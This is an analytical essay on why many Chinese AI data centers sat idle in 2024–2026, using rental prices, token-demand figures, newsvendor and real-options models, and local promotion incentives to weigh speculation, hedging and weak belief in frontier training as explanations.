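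Companies had also begun to withdraw from training by then. Kai-Fu Lee, founder of the model developer 01.AI, argued that no company should insist on pre-training once its models were no better than free, open ones. He put the cost of one training run at 3 to 4 million dollars. Wallstreetcn reports that by the second half of 2024, nearly half of China's registered models had shifted toward applications. R1 strengthened Lee's argument by providing an excellent free alternative, and it probably hastened the decline that the Economic Observer reported.

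R1 also increased demand for data centers. It reasons at length before it answers, so each question takes more computing than with an ordinary chatbot, and because the model was free, any center with enough suitable chips could offer it to customers. The small center in Lichuan, one of CAICT's success stories, offered R1 and a model from the Chinese company iFlytek in February 2025 and was mostly full three months later. The glut began before R1, so DeepSeek can't be its main cause, and R1 helped some centers fill.

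### What the rents show

Rents offer a separate check on the utilization figures, because an owner with idle chips has good reason to cut the price.

Rents fell even for Nvidia's H100, the most sought-after AI chip of the boom. At first, an eight-chip H100 server in China rented for 120,000 to 180,000 yuan a month, according to KrASIA's *Nvidia GPU rentals drop sharply, but experts say no cause for panic*, an English version of an October 2024 report by 36Kr. (KrASIA gives this as the price per card, which must be a mistake, since one chip would then cost more than 20 dollars an hour.) By early 2025 the rent was about 75,000 yuan, almost 60 percent below the peak. The press had already reported a sharp drop three months before R1's release, which is further evidence against the DeepSeek explanation.

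H100 rents fell outside China too. *$2 H100s* (Cheah, 2024) describes a fall on the international market from 8 dollars an hour per chip to less than 2 dollars in about a year. At 75,000 yuan a month for eight chips, the Chinese rent was around 1.80 dollars an hour per chip, close to the world price. Chinese investors had made the same bad bet as investors elsewhere, so the H100 rent alone is weak evidence of waste in western China.

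The differences in rent between chips in 2026 are more informative. Shanghai Metals Market (SMM), which reports commodity prices, also tracks server rents. The table shows its figures for eight-chip servers in July and August 2026.

| Chip | Memory per chip | Monthly rent per server (yuan) | State of the market |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H200 | 141 GB | 140,000 | Scarce |
| Nvidia H100 | 80 GB | 75,000–80,000 | Tight |
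| Huawei Ascend 910B2 | 64 GB | 13,500–15,000 | Hard to rent out |
| Nvidia A100, smaller version | 40 GB | 8,500 | Little demand |
| Nvidia RTX 4090, a gaming chip | 24 GB | 6,800–8,800 | Large clusters sold out |

The H200 figure is from August and the others are from July. Speed and memory each explain part of the spread. DeepSeek's 671-billion-parameter model needs at least 671 gigabytes of memory if each parameter takes one byte. One H200 server has 1,128 gigabytes, enough for the whole model. A server with the smaller A100s has 320 gigabytes, so a customer would need three and would lose time while the servers exchanged data. In July SMM found that most customers wanted the 80-gigabyte A100. The smaller version rented for about as much as a gaming chip, although it was made for data centers.

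SMM's *Huawei 910B2 Exit Dilemma* (2026) explains why some Huawei servers went unrented even at a low price. Potential users wanted to add them to clusters in their own data centers, but the servers belonged to a telecom operator, were in a different center and could not easily be moved. The only interested buyers were data centers with high vacancy that wanted to fill their racks. Buying the servers would raise their rack-up rate without bringing in any users. Meanwhile, the newer Huawei 910C was in short supply.

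These are mostly asking prices. SMM's chief analyst for computing, Liu Xiaolei, complained of scattered deals and opaque transaction prices, according to Yicai Global's *Shanghai Metals Market Launches Computing Power Rental Price Index*, and SMM sells that index as a solution. Reported demand may also be inflated. SMM's *Two buyers each seek 128 H100 units; suppliers question authenticity* (2026) describes two orders for 128 H100 servers each. No single supplier could fill either order as one cluster, and SMM suspected that both were larger than the buyers needed. But loose reporting can't explain why an H100 server cost at least five times as much to rent as a 910B2 server.

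### The surge of 2026

Language models process text in units called tokens, which are words or parts of words. Chinese users and programs consumed about 100 billion tokens a day in early 2024, 100 trillion at the end of 2025 and more than 140 trillion in March 2026, according to Economic Daily's *算力涨价，还会涨多久？* (2026). That is a 1,400-fold increase in about two years.

Much of the growth in demand came from longer tasks. Li Boxun, chief technology officer of the computing company Infinigence AI, says in The Business Times' *The AI token takeover in China* (2026) that an early chatbot exchange involved a few hundred Chinese characters. Exchanges with reasoning models used about 10,000 tokens, and the average passed 50,000 in 2026 as coding tools and AI agents spread.

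The token counts are rough. ByteDance's Doubao model alone passed 180 trillion tokens a day in June, more than the 175 trillion that CFi.CN's *AI算力持续短缺 算力租赁行业量价齐升* (2026) gave in December as the daily total, so the two figures must cover different things. Processing 1,400 times as many tokens also doesn't require 1,400 times as many chips, because smaller models and better software reduce the computing needed for each token. Still, the increase would remain large after any plausible correction.

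Tencent, Baidu and Alibaba raised their cloud computing prices, some by more than 30 percent, and Alibaba said its cloud had almost no idle chips. A shortage may not fully explain these increases, because new servers had also become more expensive to build and some memory chips had more than doubled in price. The rent on old H100 servers is better evidence of a shortage, since their owners had already paid for them. CFi.CN puts the rent around Beijing at 65,000 yuan a month in June and 96,000 in November.

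That looks like a rise of 48 percent, but the real rise may be smaller. In July, SMM found one operator offering 65,000 to 68,000 yuan while owners asked for 75,000 to 80,000. If CFi.CN's June figure was also a buyer's offer, asking prices rose by only 20 to 28 percent. International rents also rose, by about 40 percent between October 2025 and March 2026, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*. The rise may not last, because The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden surplus abroad in late November. Still, China was short of good chips for most of 2026, while estimates of average use at its AI centers stayed near 30 percent.

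### Did the old centers fill?

The old centers could have filled even though average use held steady. China's official AI computing capacity nearly tripled in the year to June 2026, so about 64 percent of it was less than a year old. If use of the older capacity had doubled from 30 to 60 percent while only 13 percent of the new capacity was in use, the average would still be 30 percent. Nobody has published figures that follow the same centers from 2024 to 2026, which would show whether they filled.

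New centers take time to fill even when they have customers. *GDS Q3 2026* (Sean, 2026) reports that new halls at GDS, one of China's largest data center landlords, need 12 months to fill, and that its competitor VNET had 330 megawatts not yet in use. If all of China's new AI capacity had opened at an even pace and filled steadily over 12 months, it would have been half full on average in June 2026. If every older center had also been full, the national rate would have been about 68 percent. Normal delay could therefore explain 32 percentage points of unused capacity, less than half of the 70 that the usual estimate implies. This calculation generously assumes that full halls are busy.

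The rest must come from capacity that did not match demand, or from flaws in the 30 percent estimate. Zheng Zheng, the Shanghai network manager, described three kinds of mismatch to Yicai Global. Training requires large clusters while inference needs small units, demand peaks at certain hours with no cheaper off-peak rate to encourage customers to shift their work, and places with cheap power lack customers. Liang (2026), in *China faces AI compute divide as advanced capacity falls short*, adds software incompatibility and poor scheduling, and finds that the unused capacity is among lower- and mid-tier equipment.

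Everlyn and colleagues trace the lack of customers to how Chinese data centers developed. They were built up around many small customers, whereas American ones were built up around a few enormous tenants. Free space in a building divided among small customers tends to be scattered in pieces, each with too little power for a large group of AI servers. A landlord can therefore have a high vacancy rate and still have no single hall suitable for a tenant like ByteDance.

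Empty buildings also could not relieve the shortage of chips, because a company that needed another 10,000 good chips could use a half-empty hall in Gansu only if somebody could supply them. 赛格大道 estimates that China could make about 2.6 million AI chips in 2026 on its most advanced production lines, against demand for at least 4.2 million.

### Ulanqab and the centers that failed

Ulanqab is a city in Inner Mongolia about 300 kilometers from Beijing. 赛格大道 attributes the city's rise to cheap electricity, government support and its position near the capital. A signal takes only about two milliseconds to travel that far, and engineers can get there without a long journey.

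The usual figures exaggerate Ulanqab's growth. 赛格大道 reports that capacity grew more than tenfold, from about 1.2 gigawatts in 2025 to 12.5 gigawatts in June 2026, but the first figure is capacity online and the second includes projects still in planning. Everlyn and colleagues count just over 24 gigawatts for all of China, so most of the 12.5 gigawatts was probably not running.

*VNET Bayin Ulanqab* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, gives a firmer estimate for one campus in the city, based partly on satellite images. By October 2026 the campus had 221 megawatts of power for computing equipment and chips equal in performance to about 123,000 H100s. Epoch AI expects the equivalent of 388,000 by the third quarter of 2027. It thinks the chips are Huawei 910Cs and that ByteDance may own and use them. Huawei has a similar site in Horinger, also in Inner Mongolia, where Epoch AI estimates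 the equivalent of 81,000 H100s, including some older 910B chips. Satellite images can't show how heavily the chips are used, but companies would be unlikely to keep expanding these sites if a western location or Chinese chips made a center useless.

In Guangzhou, one of China's largest cities, a computing project failed in early 2026. 赛格大道 reports that the company behind it, Nongshang Environment (农尚环境), ran out of money after shareholders did not pay in the capital they had promised, and all work stopped. The case shows that being close to users was not enough to save a badly funded project, even in a year when computing was scarce, but it does not prove that the center would have lacked customers.

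The unnamed western park is a closer comparison. It has a hall for 100,000 Chinese chips, but its racks are less than 20 percent full and it loses on the order of ten million yuan a year. At Ulanqab, VNET supplies the building and power, while the tenant probably brings its own chips and the engineers to run them. ByteDance rents nearly all of its data center space and occupies about a fifth of the capacity delivered in China, so one contract with it can fill a campus. A local government that builds before it has customers has to guess which chips they will want, and only a handful of companies could rent a hall that holds 100,000 chips.

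### Early capacity and unfit capacity

Sixth Tone compares the idle centers to the "dark fiber" of the 1990s, the American cables that companies laid during the internet boom. By some estimates, 85 to 95 percent of them went unused for years before they carried traffic for Google and Netflix. The comparison fits land, buildings and power connections, which remain useful until customers arrive. In places that large tenants wanted, such as Ulanqab, much of this capacity was built ahead of demand and was filling in 2026. Demand also caught up with the H100 clusters, which owners struggled to rent out in 2024 and customers could not find enough of by 2026.

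Some small centers built before there was demand for them also found a use later, provided that someone could get a useful model running on them. Lichuan did this in three months. Centers without such people could offer customers little in 2026 that they had not offered in 2024, and the low rents for older equipment suggest that many were still in that position.

Chips lose value faster than cables. Dealers in A100s made money in 2023, according to Wallstreetcn, but by early 2025 many of the cards were still in their boxes. An A100 had cost nearly 100,000 yuan. An owner who paid that much for each of eight 40-gigabyte cards and rented out the server at the 2026 rate of 8,500 yuan a month would need almost eight years to recover the price of the chips, not counting electricity. Those cards were unfit for the demand that came, and they would lose more value the longer their owners waited. SMM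 thinks the Huawei 910B2 could regain some value if inference on Chinese models keeps growing, but in July 2026 it was still a buyer's market.

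## What can unused capacity reveal about what its builders expected?

The owners of those A100s bought them because they expected customers, even though the chips later sat idle. A reader who judged the owners of H100 clusters by how much the clusters were used would have called them foolish in 2024 and farsighted in 2026, though their beliefs when they ordered the chips were the same in both years.

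Underused data centers can be evidence of what their builders expected, because heavy underuse is more likely to follow from some expectations than from others. The larger that difference in likelihood, the stronger the evidence.

### How far idleness should change a reader's mind

Intelligence analysts face the same problem when they infer a government's intentions from what it does. Zlotnick, in *Bayes' Theorem for Intelligence Analysis*, describes a method that he and others tested at the CIA. The analyst assumes that one hypothesis is true and estimates how probable the evidence would then be, and afterwards does the same for the rival hypothesis. Dividing the first probability by the second gives the likelihood ratio, which updates the odds:

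revised odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

If a foreign army is twice as likely to move troops to the border when war is coming as when it is not, the likelihood ratio is 2, and news of a troop movement doubles the estimated odds of war.

Suppose, using made-up numbers, that after a building boom the size of China's, the chance of heavy underuse is 60 percent if officials only weakly believed that frontier training would soon pay off, and 50 percent if they strongly believed it. Heavy underuse is then 1.2 times as likely under weak belief as under strong belief. A reader who initially put the probability of weak belief at 50 percent would raise it to about 55 percent after seeing heavy underuse, and one who started at 20 percent would raise it to about 23 percent.

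The two probabilities are close because most known causes of idleness can occur under either belief. A center with too few chips to train a large model will lack training customers whether or not anyone in Beijing expects AGI. *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*, Richards Heuer's guide for CIA analysts, compares such evidence to a fever, from which a doctor can tell that a patient is ill but not which illness the patient has.

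Repeated reports of idle centers add little evidence when they describe the same buildings. Three independent articles, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.2, would raise the probability of weak belief from 50 to 63 percent. But if all three describe the same empty buildings, the second and third mostly confirm that the buildings are empty, and the probability rises only to about 55 percent.

The example also leaves out the boom itself. People who doubt that an investment will pay usually invest less. Suppose that construction on this scale had a probability of 0.8 under strong belief and 0.6 under weak belief. The probability of both the boom and the underuse is then 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40 under strong belief and 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 under weak belief. The ratio of weak to strong drops to 0.9, so someone who started at even odds would now give weak belief a probability of 47 percent. Treating the waste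 as a sign of doubt therefore requires explaining why doubters built so much. Possible explanations include demand for ordinary computing and the wish to develop poor regions, but they need evidence of their own.

Other observations could be much more informative than the national utilization rate. For example, central officials might control a large cluster of good chips and leave it idle while a leading AI developer was asking to use it. Strong believers would hardly ever do this. If this behavior had a probability of 0.4 under weak belief and 0.05 under strong belief, the ratio would be 8, and seeing it would raise the probability of weak belief from 50 to 89 percent.

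### Choosing capacity when demand is uncertain

A builder who is uncertain about demand may sensibly build more capacity than it expects to need. The standard rule for how much more comes from the newsvendor model, named after a newspaper seller who must buy the day's copies before knowing how many people will want one.

Each additional unit of capacity has two possible outcomes. If demand is high enough, the unit saves the builder the cost of a shortage, such as a lost sale or a delayed project. If not, the unit sits unused and the builder bears the cost of a surplus. It makes sense to keep adding units until the two expected costs are equal, which happens when:

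chance that demand is covered = shortage cost ÷ (shortage cost + surplus cost)

If a shortage costs three times as much per unit as a surplus, the builder should install enough capacity to have a 3 ÷ (3 + 1), or 75 percent, chance of meeting demand. The table applies this rule to highly uncertain demand, which follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a mean of 100 units and a standard deviation of 50.

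| Shortage cost compared with surplus cost | Best capacity | Expected use | Chance that use is 30 percent or less |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 times | 72 | 88% | 6% |
| 3 times | 134 | 69% | 12% |
| 9 times | 164 | 60% | 15% |
| 99 times | 216 | 46% | 24% |

The top row describes an ordinary business that buys a unit for 5 yuan and sells it for 7. It misses 2 yuan of profit on each unit it is short and loses 5 yuan on each unit it can't sell, so it should buy less than average demand. Likewise, a private landlord with thin margins and his own money at stake has little reason to build ahead of demand.

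A cautious government might think a shortage is three times as bad as a surplus, in which case it would expect to use 69 percent of its capacity. If it thought a shortage was nine times as bad, it would expect to use 60 percent. Ordinary caution therefore would not lead it to expect only 30 percent use. To plan for that, it would have to build about 333 units, which would be justified only if a shortage were more than half a million times as bad as a surplus.

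But a sensible planner could still end up at 30 percent through bad luck, in about one case in eight or one in six. The cities were mostly hoping for business from the same AI companies, so when those companies stopped training, demand fell short everywhere at once. If hundreds of Chinese cities had each faced separate demand, good and bad luck would have canceled out, and the national figure would have been close to the expected one.

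Competition for the same customers can also lead to very low use, even if no builder had extreme expectations. Suppose three cities each see the same likely demand of 100 units. Each follows the rule correctly and builds 134 units, but ignores the other two. Together they have 402 units, so when the 100 units of demand arrive, their data centers are about 25 percent full.

In the model, a unit is in use if it has a customer, so the results can be compared with the share of capacity that customers rent, but not with Tencent's 30 percent.

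### A bet that usually fails

Many people who expect AGI think the need for computing will probably grow at a normal rate but might become enormous. A bell curve doesn't fit that expectation, because it makes very high demand almost impossible.

Suppose demand has a 10 percent chance of being 1,000 units and a 90 percent chance of being 100, and each unit of shortage costs 19 times as much as each unit of surplus. Under the rule, the builder needs at least a 95 percent chance of meeting demand. Building 100 units gives only a 90 percent chance, so the builder should build 1,000.

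The expected costs confirm this. If the builder installs 100 units, it has a 10 percent chance of being 900 short, at a cost of 19 each, so the expected cost is 1,710. If it installs 1,000, it has a 90 percent chance of having 900 too many, at a cost of 1 each, so the expected cost is 810. The larger project costs less than half as much on average, even though there is a 90 percent chance that only 10 percent of its capacity will be used.

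The imbalance can be milder and still leave most of a project idle. If the high demand were 333 units instead of 1,000, the builder would build 333 and use 30 percent of them nine times out of ten. Idle capacity can therefore be consistent with a strong belief in a large payoff. A builder who makes such a bet thinks the most likely result is that most of the capacity will sit idle.

Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta, described a bet of this kind on an earnings call in October 2025. He said that some people expected superintelligence within a few years and others in five, seven or more, and that he wanted to build capacity early to be ready for "the most optimistic cases" (Meta, 2025). He also told analysts that Meta wanted to be sure it was not "underinvesting," according to Bloomberg's *Meta's 2026 Plan to Spend Even More on AI Shakes Investors* (2025). Zuckerberg evidently thought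 a shortage of capacity would be worse than a surplus. If superintelligence took longer than the optimists hoped and some of Meta's data centers stood idle, that would not show that he had never believed in it.

The same arithmetic shows that a project's size reveals little about its builder's beliefs. If a shortage is 19 times as bad as a surplus, building 1,000 units makes sense for anyone who puts the chance of high demand above 5 percent. If the two were equally bad, the chance would have to be above 50 percent. An outsider who sees only the 1,000 units can't tell a confident builder from a doubtful one who is very afraid of falling behind.

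Data centers built as a bet on a sudden surge in frontier training would still need large clusters of good, closely linked chips to be useful if the surge came. Fifty scattered centers with a mix of older chips would sit idle in the likely case that no surge came, and they would be nearly as useless if one did. The kind of capacity built is therefore better evidence of a lopsided bet than the amount left unused.

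### The value of waiting

A data center builder can often wait a year to see how demand develops before deciding, while the newsvendor has to buy each day's papers that day. Economists, notably Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck, worked out how much the option to wait is worth when an investment can't be undone.

*Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* (Pindyck, 1990) gives the example of a factory that costs $800 and makes one widget a year forever. A widget sells for $100 now, but next year the price will change permanently to either $150 or $50, with equal probability. At an interest rate of 10 percent, building now is worth $300 on average after the cost of the factory. Waiting a year and building only if the price rises is worth $386 today, so the option to wait is worth the difference, $86. Building now would be the better choice only if the factory cost less than $642.

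The option to wait also affects how much a company should build. In a numerical example from Pindyck's *Irreversible Investment, Capacity Choice, and the Value of the Firm* (1986), a company would install 1.5 units of capacity if it knew future demand for certain. If demand fluctuates by 20 percent a year, it should install only 0.67 units and add more later. A company that accounted for the uncertainty but ignored the value of waiting would install about 2.3 units, more than three times the right amount.

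Companies that follow this rule rarely have much idle capacity. With 0.67 units, demand in Pindyck's example would have to fall by two-thirds before any capacity went unused, and by 90 percent before only 30 percent of it was in use. The company with 2.3 units would have idle capacity from the first day. Widespread idleness soon after opening is therefore a sign that builders gave little weight to waiting.

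The builders may have had good reasons not to wait. Pindyck notes that a company sometimes has to invest quickly to forestall a competitor, and that waiting is worth less when an opportunity is about to expire. A local subsidy offered for one year is such an opportunity, and so is the chance to become a computing hub if the government will choose only a few. A builder may also go ahead because somebody else will bear most of the loss. Strong belief in imminent demand is only one of several reasons not to wait, and the others have nothing to do with AI.

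Delaying a purchase saves much more on chips than on buildings. Suppose a data center costs 100 million yuan, of which 30 million pays for a building that lasts 30 years and 70 million for chips that last five. Each idle year wastes 1 million yuan of the building's value and 14 million of the chips'. An owner who expects customers in three years would therefore waste 3 million yuan by constructing only the building now, but 45 million by also filling it with chips. Waiting would probably also get the owner faster chips for the same money.

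Someone who wanted spare capacity as a precaution would therefore start with land, power connections and buildings, and buy most of the chips when customers appeared. Empty racks fit that strategy much better than idle servers do. Nvidia chips are an important exception. After the United States restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, Chinese buyers had reason to fear that the next year's Nvidia chips would be unavailable, so it made sense to buy early. They had less reason to stock up on Chinese chips that they expected to improve and remain on sale.

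### Is waste harder to fake than words?

Chinese plans and speeches describe AI as a priority, but officials could write them whether or not they believed it. Underused data centers look like better evidence because they are expensive to build. *Robert Jervis*, Snyder's account of the political scientist's work, credits him with the distinction behind this intuition, which he drew in 1970. *Signals* are statements or actions that an actor can easily produce whatever its real intentions, while *indices* are behavior that takes too many resources, or is too much a part of the actor, to fake. In this sense, the State Council's goal of leading the world in AI by 2030 is a signal, while hundreds of half-empty data centers look more like an index.

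The waste is hard to fake, since no government would build data centers across a dozen provinces and leave them idle just to convince foreigners that it was relaxed about AGI. Unused capacity can also be a signal even if the government didn't intend to send one. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University that studied costly signals in AI in 2023, points out that not all signals are intentional and that some turn out to be costly by accident.

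An observer still has to work out what the waste is evidence of. A sacrifice distinguishes between two kinds of actor only if one of them would refuse to make it. Patell and Guest (2026) face this problem in *Demonstrating Restraint*, which examines how the United States could convince rivals that it would not use powerful AI to destroy them. An aggressive government might make the same sacrifices as a restrained one, wait until it had the advantage and then attack. Similarly, Chinese officials could have tolerated badly planned local data centers whether they held strong or weak beliefs about frontier training, especially when cities and companies paid much of the bill.

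People can manipulate indices too. The data centers that wanted stranded Huawei servers just to raise their rack-up rate were trying to do this. A city may also have built a new computing center to show its superiors that local officials were carrying out national policy. In that case the center is a fairly good index of what those officials thought would please Beijing, but a much weaker one of whether anyone in Beijing expected AGI.

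How the state allocates scarce resources would be a more reliable sign of what it expects from AI than unused capacity. A ministry can praise frontier training without giving anything up, and it can tolerate waste when someone else pays for it. But when it allocates a limited supply of the best chips, giving them to one user means refusing another.

### Three conditions for the evidence to count

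Unused data centers are evidence of what the Chinese state believed about frontier training only if the people who decided to build them already held that belief, and if other motives would have led to a different outcome.

Much of East Data West Computing was planned too early to show what officials thought of frontier training in 2024. The NDRC chose the hub regions, including Gansu and Ningxia, in 2021, before ChatGPT. Centers ordered from the spring of 2023 onward could reflect the views of at least the people who ordered them.

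Even evidence from the right period goes out of date. Zlotnick recalls that in the summer of 1962 Soviet leaders gave assurances that their military aid to Cuba was purely defensive. Even an analyst who trusted them would have had to allow for their changing their minds later. Patell and Guest add that a state's aims can change because new people take power or because the same people change what they want. A project that officials approved in 2023 is weak evidence of what they believed after DeepSeek's success in 2025, and even weaker evidence of their beliefs in late 2026.

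Officials may also have become more doubtful about AI spending because they read about empty data centers in 2024. If so, a cautious speech from 2025 would not show that they had doubts when construction began.

Outsiders easily overlook the question of who decided because they tend to see foreign governments as more unified than they are. *Hypotheses on Misperception* (Jervis, 1968) argues that observers see only a foreign government's finished policy and look for a rational plan behind it, although they know their own government's policies come out of bargaining, misunderstandings and subordinates who ignore instructions. In the late 1880s, American and German agents in Samoa provoked each other without orders. Each government assumed that its own agents were obeying instructions and that the other side's conduct was official policy, which made the dispute harder to settle.

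Patell and Guest quote a finding that Chinese military researchers treated the abilities of Google DeepMind, a private company's laboratory, as an extension of American state power. An American who reads a half-empty computing park in Shaanxi as a decision by Xi Jinping makes a similar assumption. The park is evidence about the people who approved and paid for it. It is evidence about central officials only with respect to what they decided themselves, such as which hubs to approve, or what they knew about and chose not to stop. They cannot fully claim ignorance, because ministries were already asking for stronger justification in half-empty areas in October 2023.

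The hardest problem is that officials may have had other motives. Jervis observes that people often cite evidence for their theory without noticing that it fits other theories equally well. Building a data center in Gansu, far from the engineers, fits the idea that officials were in no hurry to train frontier models. It fits the aims of using cheap electricity and developing the region just as well, and the NDRC gave those reasons openly. The location could be evidence that officials were in no hurry only if they had turned down a site that was better for training and served those other aims equally well.

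### What each reading predicts

Jervis advises decision-makers to decide in advance what evidence would count for and against their theories, so that they know what should surprise them. *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses* recommends doing this in a table, with hypotheses across the top and evidence down the side. The analyst checks whether the evidence in each row fits some hypotheses better than others, and gives more weight to evidence that contradicts a hypothesis than to evidence that is consistent with it.

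The three readings of the Chinese waste could all be true at once. A mayor could have speculated on a computing park while a ministry in Beijing wanted reserves and a third official doubted that frontier training would pay. Speculative overbuilding is mainly a claim about cities and investors, while weak belief is a claim about the people who set national priorities. Proof that cities speculated would therefore explain the idle buildings without showing what central officials believed.

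Cluster size mainly helps test whether the unused centers are a hedge. Small, scattered centers would be a poor reserve for frontier training, but speculators and doubters might both build them. Upkeep is another test, because a reserve has to work when somebody needs it. The lack of a published plan for a reserve is weaker evidence, because a government might keep the plan secret. It would be harder to hide years of spending on engineers, repairs and test runs at centers with no customers.

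Later policy is the best way to distinguish weak belief in frontier training from local speculation. Central officials who believed that frontier training would soon pay off, and then learned that cities had wasted good chips, would try to get those chips to the leading developers quickly. Officials who did not believe this could restrict new projects and let the existing centers look for ordinary customers. The last row of the table covers decisions that central officials made themselves after they knew of the waste.

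| Evidence | Speculative overbuilding | Deliberate hedge | Weak belief that frontier training would soon pay off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cluster size | Whatever local budgets and subsidies allowed, often too small for training | A few large clusters, or sites with room to grow into them | Mostly modest centers for inference and ordinary computing |
| Location | Wherever cities offered land and money, inside or outside the hubs | Sites with spare power and fast links, chosen centrally | Sites chosen for cheap power, regional development or local users, not for training |
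| Chips | Whatever was available or eligible for subsidy, often mixed | Buildings first and most chips later, except chips that might become unavailable | Little effort to gather the best chips in one place |
| Upkeep | Neglect once the center had opened or the subsidy had arrived | Steady spending on staff, repairs and tests while the center was idle | Enough for existing customers, with no special effort to keep training clusters ready |
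| Later policy | Limits on local projects, mergers and sales, whatever Beijing believed about AI | Continued funding for idle capacity and a way to call on it in a shortage | Limits on new building and support for applications, with no rush to move good chips to frontier developers |

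## Was it speculative overbuilding by local governments and companies?

Most Chinese commentators on the idle data centers blame speculation, and they have a good case. A mayor could benefit from a new data center before it had any customers, and if none came, someone else usually took the loss. Companies with shrinking businesses also rushed into the boom. None of this required officials to have any view about AGI.

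### Why a mayor would want a data center

Higher officials choose China's local leaders, so a mayor's career depends on impressing superiors rather than voters. Economists call the resulting competition a promotion tournament. The best-known evidence for it is *Political Turnover and Economic Performance* (2005), in which Hongbin Li and Li-An Zhou studied top provincial leaders from 1979 to 1995. They found that leaders whose provincial economies grew faster were more likely to be promoted and less likely to lose their posts.

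Victor Shih, Christopher Adolph and Mingxing Liu disputed this in *Getting Ahead in the Communist Party* (2012), finding no evidence that growth raised anyone's rank within the party elite. Education, the revenue a province collected and ties to top leaders mattered more. Pierre Landry, Xiaobo Lü and Haiyan Duan later found in *Does Performance Matter?* (2018) that economic performance counted for more in the promotion of county and city leaders than of provincial ones.

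The tournament idea holds up against its critics for cities and counties, where many of the idle centers are. But these studies measured growth and revenue. None tested whether opening a data center helps an official's career, though the argument requires only that officials thought it would.

赛格大道 explains why local governments and companies might have overbuilt. Beijing wants China to have computing power that foreigners can't cut off. A mayor can't easily show that ability to a visiting superior, but a data center has an investment total, a number of racks and an opening ceremony. Local governments therefore report money spent and capacity installed, while companies care about hours of chip time sold and the cost of each answer. A center can do very well on the local government's measures and have no customers. The article cites no interviews with officials, so this is an informed reading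 of their motives.

The places that built or planned AI centers fit the explanation of speculative overbuilding well. 赛格大道 counts 458 tenders for them in 2024, some from counties. Dong'e, a county in Shandong known for a medicine made from donkey hide, had planned a center costing 1.5 billion yuan. The coal-mining city of Jixi, near the Russian border, agreed with a construction company from Hainan, at the other end of the country, on a 14-billion-yuan center, according to Che. That is about a third of the direct investment all eight hubs had received by June 2024, though the sum was agreed rather than spent. An anonymous employee of an AI chip start-up told Che that provincial governments gave little thought to how such centers would operate once built.

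Gaotai, a county in Gansu, announced an AI center in early 2023. Builders started work in the third quarter of 2024 and should finish in early 2027, according to World Construction Network. Chinese local leaders often change posts within a few years, so the official who announces a center like this may have moved on by the time it needs customers.

### Who pays when no customers come

The Hungarian economist János Kornai said socialist factories had a *soft budget constraint*, meaning they could lose money year after year because the state always rescued them. Managers who expect a rescue invest too much because they benefit if a project succeeds but don't bear the full loss if it fails.

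Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a data center costs 100 million yuan and has a 20 percent chance of being worth 250 million and an 80 percent chance of being worth nothing. On average, the project loses 50 million yuan. But suppose the city keeps all of the gain if the center succeeds, while banks and higher levels of government absorb 90 percent of the loss if it fails. The city then has a 20 percent chance of gaining 150 million and an 80 percent chance of losing 10 million, for an average gain of 22 million. Building the center can therefore make financial sense for the city even if the mayor thinks it will probably fail.

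Chinese local governments do much of their borrowing through companies they own. 赛格大道 reports that these companies, many already deep in debt, bear most of the cost of local computing centers. How far they can count on the state to cover their losses is disputed. In November 2024 the central government approved a 10-trillion-yuan program that let local governments replace hidden debts with cheaper official bonds. The local governments still have to repay the bonds, so this was not a complete rescue, but it showed lenders that Beijing would rather refinance such debts than let the borrowers fail.

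The collapse of the property market also encouraged data center construction. Local governments had sold land to developers for decades, and by the Finance Ministry's count their income from it fell from 8.7 trillion yuan in 2021 to 4.9 trillion in 2024. They needed another source of growth, and builders needed other projects. Caiwei Chen's 2025 report in MIT Technology Review opens with a former real estate contractor who had moved into AI data centers in 2023. She gives his name only as Xiao Li, or "young Li," which is too common to identify him.

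People who moved from property into computing seem to have brought some of the boom's habits with them. Irene and Nick cite the magazine China Economic Weekly, which found in February 2025 that Ningxia, Xinjiang, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia had rushed to build computing parks, expecting customers to follow. Hu Rong, who chairs a data company in Wuhu, warned against trading AI chips like houses, according to *警惕算力泡沫*, the Huxiu article on the computing bubble. Chips lose value quickly, as buyers of A100s discovered.

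The slump also left cities poorer, which should have made them build less, so it could add to the boom only where someone was still willing to lend or invest. In a securities firm's report, *国产算力G端篇*, 缪 (2024) argued that local money was plentiful because issuers had sold 314 billion yuan of bonds for science and innovation in the first seven months of 2024. But such bonds pay for many kinds of technology, and the figure doesn't show how much went to data centers.

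Guizhou should be the best test of whether data centers are profitable for a poor province, because it started building them long before the AI boom. The Strategist asserts that the province has not made a profit on its data centers despite large subsidies, but gives no accounts for the centers. It also mentions the province's debts, corruption in its data industry and its rank of 22nd among provincial economies. That rank depends on Guizhou's population and all its other industries, so it is not evidence of how the data centers have performed. Guizhou is heavily in debt, but nobody has shown how much of the debt came from computing.

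CAICT praises Wuxi, a rich city near Shanghai, for pooling the capacity of 20 computing centers on one platform. By 2025 the platform had served 17 companies and done about 24 million yuan of business. That is less than the half-empty western center's running costs for a year, though the 20 centers presumably also have customers who don't use the platform.

### How much the subsidies were worth

Local governments subsidized both the construction and the use of data centers. The table shows some of the published amounts. Huxiu lists the amounts for Hunan, Hubei, Wuhu and Guiyang. 张 and 徐 (2026) describe the fund in Jiujiang, a city on the Yangtze that also offers computing subsidies and electricity rebates.

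| Place | Support | Recipient |
|---|---|---|
| Hunan | 10 percent of equipment and software costs, up to 20 million yuan, for centers above 0.05 EFLOPS | Builder |
| Hubei | Vouchers worth 50 million yuan in 2025, covering 10 percent of a computing bill | User |
| Wuhu | Vouchers worth 100 million yuan a year | User |
| Guiyang and Gui'an | Vouchers worth 20 million yuan a year | User |
| Jiujiang | A 2-billion-yuan investment fund, chiefly for power and computing infrastructure, with 1.085 billion already placed | Builder |

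These amounts are too small to make an empty data center profitable. Hunan's largest grant would cover about eight months of running costs at a thousand-chip center. Builders still have to pay at least 90 percent of the equipment bill, and vouchers are worth nothing to a center without users. Most builders would therefore have miscalculated if they had built for the subsidies alone.

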